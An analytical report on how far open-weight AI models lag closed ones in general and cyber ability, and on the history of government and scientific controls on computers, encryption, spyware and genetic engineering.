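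The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on another combined index to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had been released. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1-405B started 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on its release.

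Mozilla, which favours open models, gives a figure of about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The report uses a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, with data from the testing group METR.

Many of these models are too large for a home computer. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has about a trillion parameters, and running a model that size requires renting or buying specialised machines. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card take somewhat longer to catch up, but they match frontier performance within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*. So the leading companies' best work reaches organisations that can afford servers in months, and hobbyists perhaps half a year after that.

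### How far they trail in cybersecurity

General ability is only a rough guide to danger, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The testing began with 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a piece of software does. The tasks have four levels of difficulty: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with several years' experience, and eight an expert. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months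 before it.

AISI also measured whether the models could carry out a long attack by themselves. One of its simulated networks represents a company with about 20 computers. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cybersecurity.

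AISI's overall estimate was therefore four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so actual costs may differ. The comparison also leaves out tasks that only one model in a pair could solve reliably.

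AISI acknowledges several limits. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI had fewer networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The study covered a period before open-weight developers had time to respond to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen in April 2026.

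Open-weight developers needed about half a year to come close to GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. Barry measured the gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), using a version of Epoch's index restricted to cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. They add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. By the time GLM-5.3 reached 160, the leading closed models had reached 171.

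In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and the model scored somewhat lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. But a few months later, AISI reported similar findings in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An open-weight model from November had matched a closed one from June on three new simulated networks with better security, and AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held". Because closed models had improved so much while the gap held steady, anyone could now download a far more capable hacking tool than a year before.

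### Why the estimates differ

| Measurement | What it compares | What counts as catching up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | A tie within the margin of error | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Winning 5% of resampled comparisons | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | A higher score | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | An equal or higher score | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
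| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Similar success rate | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Similar progress | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Combined cyber tests | Similar score | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's two figures for May 2026 come from the same models and tests, but requiring the open-weight model to score higher, rather than come close, adds two months to the lag. The measured lag also depends on timing, because it is shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out. Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day in the period, including the long waits between releases, whereas Raschka's 64 days is the lag on a single day when it was short.

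The measured lag probably depends most on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret ones. A developer can tune a model to do well on a public test, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this. Two indexes from the same company can also rank models differently. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that the model scored 55 in October on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That put it behind only one closed model and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 53. But Kimi was only level with Fable 5.1 on the firm's Progress Index, which Raschka used because it allows comparisons over time.

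All these measurements count from when a closed model becomes public, or at least from when testers can get a score for it. Developers sometimes have a model for months before that, so the full time between a capability first existing and becoming downloadable is longer. Defenders benefit from the extra time only if the developer lets them use the model early, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

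Open-weight models probably trail closed ones in real work by more than the headline figures of three or four months. The secret tests suggest this. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely and writes the newsletter Interconnects, also considers closed models more robust and generally useful than open ones with similar scores. But even ten months is far less than the 40 or 53 months that the formula gives for a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget.

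### Why followers arrive so early

Part of the answer is that the developers who release weights are much richer than that. With a halving time of six months, a four-month lag implies that the follower has about 60 per cent of the leader's budget. The Chinese companies behind most of the best open-weight models are wealthy, but their budgets are probably smaller than that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If that sevenfold difference applied to individual training runs, the formula would give a lag of about 17 months.

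The same pattern appears in individual models. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. If better algorithms halved the compute required every eight months, a reduction that large should have taken 28 months. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure "speculative", but it would have to be about seven times too high to be consistent with that rate.

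So followers must be learning from leaders in ways that the formula leaves out. Much of this learning comes from ordinary scientific publication. When researchers publish a better training method, rivals can use it without repeating the failed experiments that preceded it. Even without a paper, competitors can learn from a new product that a problem has a solution. But Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for the training data. A competent team can still work out a good deal from the weights and a technical description.

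Another shortcut is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions and tasks to a stronger model, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering how to get good answers in the first place. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, because an ordinary customer account gives access to the answers.

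Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Outsiders can't easily check this, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's uneven abilities are consistent with the accusation. British and American government testers gave the model 41 known flaws in a web browser component and measured how far it got in exploiting them. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 per cent, against 76.2 per cent for leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Yet by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3's general ability was only 95 days behind. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn a lot about programming but little about hacking. The testers could see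 abilities that a paying customer could not because they had switched off the American models' safeguards.

If that is right, a developer can keep some capabilities from spreading by refusing to display them. The evidence is mixed, though. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The model resembled a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability, but one from February 2026 in hacking skills. Either its developer, Z.ai, did not depend on distillation for these skills, or blocking the most dangerous answers did not prevent it from acquiring them. Programming and hacking also overlap, so a model that learns a lot about programming will learn something about hacking.

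Leaks and theft can remove the lag altogether. Llama was leaked, and in January 2024 someone working for a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of a Mistral model that the company had not meant to publish. A thief needs neither the leader's budget nor its researchers, so the formula can't be used to estimate how long a theft takes. That depends on the developer's security and on who is trying to get past it.

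Most open-weight models spread simply because their developers want them to. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computers to serve them (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, which could help Moonshot compete with American rivals at a scale far beyond its own computing capacity. Rivalry and profit usually encourage a company to keep a valuable model to itself, but they can encourage a company that is behind and short of chips to release one.

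The performance effect has still kept the leaders in front. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert expects closed developers to pull further ahead in at least one area, perhaps by training on feedback from their own users. He was also surprised that their much larger computing budgets had not already produced a growing lead. The formula implies such a lead, so its absence suggests that copying has become faster at about the same rate as spending has become more unequal.

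### Why nobody can recall a released model

A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can delete the file from its website, but copies stay on other people's computers, and the developer generally has no record of where those copies went next. People can keep using the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one.

Safeguards built into an AI model don't keep it under control once it spreads, because users can remove them. A law requiring every developer to recall dangerous models wouldn't solve the problem either, because copies cost almost nothing to make, take up little space and work as well as the original.

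Releasing a harmful model is a harder mistake to correct than holding back a harmless one, because a developer can release a model later but can't take back weights that are already public. Testers also can't be sure of finding every danger before a release, since users may later get more out of the same weights with better software. This is a good reason to test thoroughly first, but it isn't enough to show that developers should never release weights. Permanence also helps honest users. A hospital that builds a service on an open-weight model can keep its patients' data on its own computers, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model.

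A released model may become less dangerous with age, even though it stays available. If software companies actually fix the flaws it can find, it will be less useful for breaking into computer systems in three years than it is today. This works less well for biology, because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be fixed as quickly.

### Reading and writing DNA

The cost of reading DNA has fallen as dramatically as that of computing. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing a human genome cost its research centres about $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022. On average, the cost halved every 14 months. It fell fastest when a new generation of machines came into use, dropping from about $7 million in October 2007 to under $8,000 four years later. Between October 2015 and May 2022 it fell only from about $1,250 to $525, a halving time of more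 than five years. Extending the 2007–2011 trend would have greatly overestimated the later fall, and estimates of *h* for AI could be wrong in the same way.

Writing DNA matters more for control, because it turns a sequence on a screen into a physical molecule. Around 2000, companies that make genes to order charged roughly $10 per base, or letter of the genetic code. By 2018, the cheapest charged less than 10 cents, so the price of a 1,000-base gene had fallen from about $10,000 to under $100. On average, the price halved every two and a half to three years, much more slowly than the cost of training AI has fallen.

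The price of made-to-order genes is only part of the cost of using them. Suppose a laboratory project costs $100,000, including $10,000 for genes. If the genes became free, the project would still cost $90,000 for staff, equipment and other materials. Cheaper DNA helps a company that orders thousands of genes much more than it helps somebody who lacks a laboratory.

Nearly all the expense of an AI model comes before the first copy exists. Training may cost many millions of dollars, but anyone who downloads the weights pays only for the computer time to run them, which for DeepSeek V4-Pro came to 28 cents per task in AISI's comparison. Every customer for a gene has to place an order and wait for delivery, so the seller can refuse each time. A developer who publishes weights can refuse only once, before releasing them.

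AI and genetic engineering spread in some similar ways. A published DNA sequence is a file, and is as hard to recall as a model's weights. Living things also copy themselves, so a laboratory with a useful strain of yeast can grow as much of it as it likes. But the skill needed to obtain a working organism and keep it alive doesn't come with the sequence or the strain, whereas much of an AI model's skill is in the weights and comes with the download.

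## What happened when governments tried to control computers and encryption?

For most of the second half of the twentieth century, the United States and its allies tried to keep powerful computers and strong encryption away from their rivals. Both technologies became cheaper and more common every year, as AI models are doing now, and by 2000 the US government had given up most of its restrictions on them. But the restrictions had held for a long time, and people still disagree about how much they achieved. In 2013 governments tried to restrict spyware in a similar way.

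### Cold War controls on computers

Western governments coordinated their export rules through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, founded in 1949. Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China, and any member could veto another's sale. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) puts the embargo at more than 500 items. The members often quarrelled. Britain wanted to sell computers to the East, and according to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, the US let it export slower machines to keep it in CoCom.

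Soviet planners copied, bought and stole computer technology they could not make. In 1970 they ordered a 260 per cent increase in computer production, far more than their factories could deliver. They based their Ryad computers on a pirated IBM design, and bought Western machines as relations with the West improved. The Nixon administration loosened the limits on these sales, on condition that Western inspectors based in the Soviet Union could check the computers and scale down any that exceeded the agreed power. Critics pointed out that an inspector could stop a buyer from misusing a machine but not from learning from it. In 1976 a panel led by J. Fred Bucy concluded that copying was a minor problem. It was more worried that Soviet engineers would learn to design advanced computers by running and repairing them.

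The Soviet Union still lagged behind. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of its general staff, told a former American official that his country would not be able to match the quality of American weapons for a generation or two, because modern weapons depended on computers. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes".

The CoCom embargo may not fully explain why the Soviet Union fell behind in computing. Under Stalin, Soviet leaders condemned computer science as a capitalist plot while secretly pursuing it for the military. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, who ran a military computing centre, proposed that the armed forces share their computer networks with civilian economic planners, and he lost his job and his party membership for it. Ogarkov said that the Soviet system could not allow computers to become widely available.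 The embargo probably widened a gap that would have existed anyway, but it is hard to say by how much.

The evidence is better for supercomputers, which the American company Cray Research began selling in the mid-1970s. Japan could make them by the early 1980s, and in 1984 it agreed with the US on safeguards for exporting them. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that controlling exports this way worked until the mid-to-late 1980s. The machines were large, manufacturers made very few, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help for years, so anyone who acquired one secretly would have struggled to use it. Control became harder once smaller computers could do the same work.

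### A limit that kept moving

From 1991 the US Commerce Department used MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, to decide which computers needed an export licence. A 2,000-MTOPS computer could in theory carry out two billion operations, such as additions, every second. The rating is calculated from the computer's design, and real programs run more slowly, partly because processors have to wait for data. An ordinary personal computer of 1998 was rated at about 408 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The ratings of five such computers would have added up to the 2,000 MTOPS that had defined a supercomputer since 1993.

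In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Allies in the first tier could buy any computer without a licence, and a few countries in the fourth, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost none. The third tier contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy more powerful computers without a licence than military buyers could, until the government abolished the distinction in August 2000.

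| Date announced or in force | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |

The military limits announced in July 1999 and February 2000 were each due to take effect about six months later. The civilian limit stayed the same for three and a half years and then quadrupled in 13 months.

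Officials raised the export limits on computer performance because ordinary computers were overtaking them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) shows that by October 1999 a machine with eight Intel processors could reach 8,983 MTOPS. Intel expected its next processors to reach 6,250 MTOPS in a four-processor machine and 12,251 in an eight-processor machine. The two limits announced in July 1999 were just above those forecasts. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told the Senate on GAO's behalf that officials had relied on manufacturers' forecasts of what they would mass-produce next rather than waiting for actual sales.

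The administration acknowledged that the newly decontrolled computers could help to design advanced aircraft and submarine-detecting sensors, and that it would have wanted to control them if they had been less widely available. By August 2000 the limit exceeded the power of the computers Americans had used for 172 known military applications. The president's report to Congress discussed only 22 of these.

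The lower limit for military buyers depended on somebody knowing who the buyer was, and from 1996 finding out was largely the exporter's job. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences in the 1995 fiscal year but only 42 in 1997, mostly, it seems, because far fewer sales needed one. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, boasted that he had bought American computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The seller, Silicon Graphics, said its customer had described the work as environmental science. The customer was the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, another name for Chelyabinsk-70, and the Commerce Department's 1995 directory listed it as a nuclear weapons design site.

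Congress responded by giving officials ten days to object to any proposed sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. It also required inspections after delivery, but an inspector could usually confirm only that the computer was where it should be. To find out what it was calculating, an expert would have had to go through its internal data, which was expensive and intrusive. China had not allowed even ordinary inspections before June 1998.

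### Why clusters defeated the limit

Requiring a licence for powerful computers is of little use if a buyer can get the same power by combining weaker ones. In a cluster, software divides a problem among many ordinary computers, which exchange results over a network as they work. Twelve of Intel's four-processor machines, at 6,250 MTOPS each, have a theoretical total of 75,000 MTOPS, yet a civilian buyer could have bought each one without a licence even under the January 1996 limit. Their actual performance would be lower because the machines lose time passing data to one another.

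By May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisers knew of clusters, built from parts anyone could buy, that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set 15 months later. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers. The software to run a cluster was free on the internet, and universities around the world taught students to program them. An Indian computing facility on the US government's list of potential weapons developers was advertising its own cluster.

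Changing the limit could not have fixed this. A higher limit would have let buyers get bigger single machines without stopping them from building clusters. A limit low enough to stop the clusters would have required a licence for the ordinary machines inside them, which manufacturers were selling in huge numbers. GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) called the whole system "ineffective" for this reason. The Commerce and Defense Departments broadly accepted the finding but saw no need for the expert panel GAO recommended.

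The auditors collected 12 other ideas for protecting American security, and most of them had the same problem. Officials could count processors instead of operations, but a buyer could still link computers with few processors. They could control networking equipment, but companies in many countries made it cheaply. They could attach a monitoring device to each exported computer, but a buyer might tamper with it, and it could not show what the computer was working on. Another idea was to assume that other countries would get the computing power and to develop countermeasures to the weapons they might design with it.

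Countries that had a cluster still needed expertise to use it well. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A weapons laboratory might run hundreds of problems, and someone had to schedule them and move the data between processors, disks and archives. American laboratories paid manufacturers for software and support that did much of this automatically, but without that help staff had to do it by hand. Analysts at Livermore thought this would be less of an obstacle in India and China, which had plenty of skilled workers on low pay. The need for expertise therefore slowed these countries down but didn't stop them, and it would have been a bigger problem for a small group.

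Some problems are also hard to split among computers, such as those in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Calculations that must be finished in moments on a battlefield may not suit a cluster either. Traditional supercomputers remained better for such work, and manufacturers sold only about 300 of them a year, so a licence rule limited to them could still have been useful. The actual rule failed because it tried to cover computing power in general, which had become easy to assemble. This is also a difficulty for present controls on AI chips.

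### Had anyone shown that control was futile?

Two years earlier, GAO had been much less willing to give up on the controls. The government had relaxed them in 1996 largely on the basis of a 1995 Stanford University study that Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart wrote for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They concluded that nobody could control computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS any longer, and that the same would be true of 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. In September 1998, GAO found that the three researchers had offered no empirical evidence for this. For instance, they wrote that the cost of stopping leaks was no longer tolerable, but did not estimate it. They also suggested that computers become hard to track once manufacturers have sold somewhere between 200 and several thousand, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

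The auditors then looked for foreign suppliers and found few. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market. Their main competitors were in Japan and Germany, which had similar export rules. China, India and Russia could build only a few lower-quality machines, and the Chinese and Indian ones depended on American technology. GAO concluded that countries in the third tier could not readily buy a computer above 2,000 MTOPS from a foreign supplier without restrictions.

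The Commerce Department replied that asking about foreign suppliers was a relic of the Cold War. A computer made anywhere could reach China through a reseller. But these buyers were getting American computers and parts, which the US government still had some control over. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency observed that American exports were helping to make computers available abroad. By late 1999, civilian buyers in China and Russia could import processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS without a licence and assemble them into computers that officials considered too common to control.

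I would be wrong to conclude from GAO's two reports that the auditors simply changed their minds.

In 1998 nobody had shown that controlling computers was impossible. By 2000 people could cite working clusters as evidence. The Stanford researchers had predicted this trend, and GAO had agreed with that prediction, so their forecast was right even though their evidence was weak. When people call a control futile, they may mean that it cannot work, or only that it costs more than they want to pay. The Stanford study defined "uncontrollable" partly by what government and industry were willing to spend, which is a political choice. Claims that a control is futile also deserve extra scrutiny when they come from companies that want to sell the product.

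### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 the State Department classed encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Getting a licence could take months, and software companies that sold through shops and resellers often didn't know who the final customer was.

Officials first hoped to control the research itself. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted legal power over such research, but a committee that studied the question proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers. The ideas were therefore public, and the government concentrated on controlling encryption products.

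In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, that products with keys of up to 40 bits could get quick export approval. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could try every 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key, the American standard at the time, has about 65,000 times as many possible values, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to try them all.

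The compromise gave businesses too little protection for product plans or personnel records. It was not ideal for the NSA either. An agency that intercepts messages in bulk has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each one, and even weak encryption would make this difficult if enough people used it.

### How the rules weakened encryption at home

The export rules on encryption did not apply to sales inside the United States, but they affected those sales anyway. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but this was expensive, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse one. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere. A company that left security out of the original design also could not easily add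 it later.

Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. They have some credibility because they opposed the policy and had reason to call it useless. But other factors also held encryption back. It required a large initial investment and was of little benefit until nearly everyone used it, which would have discouraged companies under any rules. For much of the forty years, few people outside governments wanted encryption.

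### PGP, Clipper and the courts

The controls began to fail when software no longer had to come from a company. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the rules allowed. It soon reached users abroad. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had broken export law, but dropped the case after about three years. Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a book. It used a typeface that a computer could easily scan, so a reader abroad could turn the pages back into working software. The government did not try to stop the book, probably because the US Constitution protects publishing.

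In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked permission to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the code printed in the book. The State Department let him export the book but not the disk.

In April 1993, the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while letting the police listen in. According to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston's *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), each chip had its own key, which the government split into two halves, one for the Treasury and one for the Commerce Department's standards institute. The chip sent an identifying block of data with every call, so investigators with legal authorisation could find the right key, get both halves and unlock the conversation.

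Using the chip was voluntary, and few people wanted to use it. Only two of the 320 comments the standards institute received were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could bypass the identifying block and still use the encryption, which left the government unable to listen. The administration spent several more years trying to persuade companies to store customers' keys with approved third parties, and offered to relax the export rules in return. Companies, foreign governments and many in Congress refused.

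Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online. Instead of asking for a licence, he sued the government, arguing that the requirement violated his right to free speech. He won in a district court and, in 1999, in an appeals court. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government changed the rules first and the hearing never took place. American courts therefore never settled whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code, though the risk of losing gave the government a reason to compromise.

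By then the 56-bit standard was failing too. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. Two months later the government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products, but many customers already wanted 128 bits. By September 1999, five House committees had passed a bill to loosen the controls further. That month Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would do much the same by regulation.

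The rules of 14 January 2000 largely stopped using key length to decide what could be exported. Companies could export ordinary retail products of any strength after a single government review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Officials kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for protecting whole communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. The government had stopped trying to restrict the encryption that individuals used, because it could no longer do so effectively, but it kept some control over large systems with identifiable customers.

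### The 2013 controls on spyware

CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group, replaced it in 1996. Russia and other former opponents joined. Members agree on a common list of goods to control, but each decides which sales to license, and none can veto another's decision.

In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on "intrusion software" to their export control list, after researchers had found European spyware on the devices of activists in countries such as Bahrain. The definition covered software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate this software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, because someone carrying an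 infected phone across a border would then have been an exporter.

Security researchers objected that the definition described much of their own work. They often write code that exploits a flaw to prove that it is real, and companies hire testers to break into their networks with the same kinds of tools that criminals use. Explaining a flaw to a foreign software company or a foreign colleague might count as exporting controlled knowledge. When the US proposed its version of the rules in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Because of the legal complications, Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a hacking contest in Japan where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can repair them.

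The US withdrew its proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted knowledge that people share to report flaws or respond to attacks, and limited the control on tools to those for creating, delivering or commanding intrusion software. The US adopted its own rule in October 2021, with an exception that lets most legitimate security work go ahead without a licence.

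The controls have had some effect on individual companies. In 2016 Italy revoked the general licence that had let the spyware company Hacking Team sell to many countries, so the company had to apply for a licence for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But the industry continued to find customers. Israel, home of NSO Group and its Pegasus spyware, is not a Wassenaar member. It does license spyware exports, but it approved sales to governments that went on to spy on journalists and political opponents. A licence requirement blocks a sale only if the government chooses to refuse it. Since governments publish little about the sales they refuse, outsiders cannot tell how many the 2013 controls prevented.

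### Who paid for the delay

The supercomputer controls delayed some buyers by years, and manufacturers bore most of the visible cost. Cray applied in 1990 to sell a supercomputer to India, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after Indian engineers had built their own. Business groups called this a disaster because the Indians then competed with Cray. Supporters of the controls replied that the delay had also held up India's nuclear weapons programme. Johnston reports both arguments, and neither side could show what India would have done with the Cray.

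Estimates of the commercial damage also conflict. The Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, blamed the controls that remained after 1993 for $640 million in lost sales and 12,240 lost jobs. In a companion report in 1998, GAO noted that American manufacturers could not name any sale in the third tier that they had lost to a foreign competitor. Both may be right, because a company can lose a sale without a rival winning it. But GAO's finding makes it less likely that the controls simply shifted sales to foreign companies. Any losses fell on a few large companies that could measure them and lobby against the controls.

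The encryption controls harmed a much wider range of people. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that American companies would lose between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Ordinary users sent messages and stored records with weaker protection than they could have had, and most never knew. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, because programmers had never removed it. The attack, known as FREAK, worked on Americans as well as foreigners, 15 years after the government had dropped the rule.

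Controls on intrusion software burdened defenders before anyone knew whether the rules would hinder spyware sellers. Large companies could hire lawyers to interpret the rules, but an independent researcher who had found a flaw might reasonably have decided not to report it. Negotiators took four years to write the exemptions that removed most of this burden.

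## What happened when scientists and governments tried to control genetic engineering?

The first controls on genetic engineering came from the scientists who were inventing it, whereas governments imposed the controls on computers and encryption. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and within two years the US government had turned their advice into conditions for research grants. The government has relied mainly on grant conditions ever since, which give it strong control over universities but little over companies and individuals who fund their own work. In late 2026 Congress was still considering how to cover self-funded work.

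### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA worried biologists from the start. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, told a summer school in Sicily about his research on combining DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people discussed its hazards and prospects until midnight. Two years later, biologists at another conference decided to make their concerns public, as *A Controversy On Tape* recounts.

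In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* adds that the letter urged caution, but not a halt, in experiments with animal DNA. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from the technique, signed the letter.

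The letter also called for a conference, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 140 people attended, mostly biologists, including several from the Soviet Union, along with a few lawyers, officials and journalists. They agreed to end the pause and to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Biological precautions included using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought that a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, should not go ahead for the time being.

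The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. Every institution that received NIH money for such work had to set up a committee to review experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grant. Britain went further in 1978 by making it a legal duty to notify the authorities of such work, whoever funded it.

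### Why the pause held

Biologists seem to have observed the pause almost without exception, but they gave up little by doing so, since it lasted seven months and covered a small part of biology. Few laboratories could do the experiments yet, and the people who ran those laboratories knew one another. Many also feared that politicians would step in if scientists did not restrain themselves. Once the guidelines existed, researchers who ignored them risked their careers as well as their reputations.

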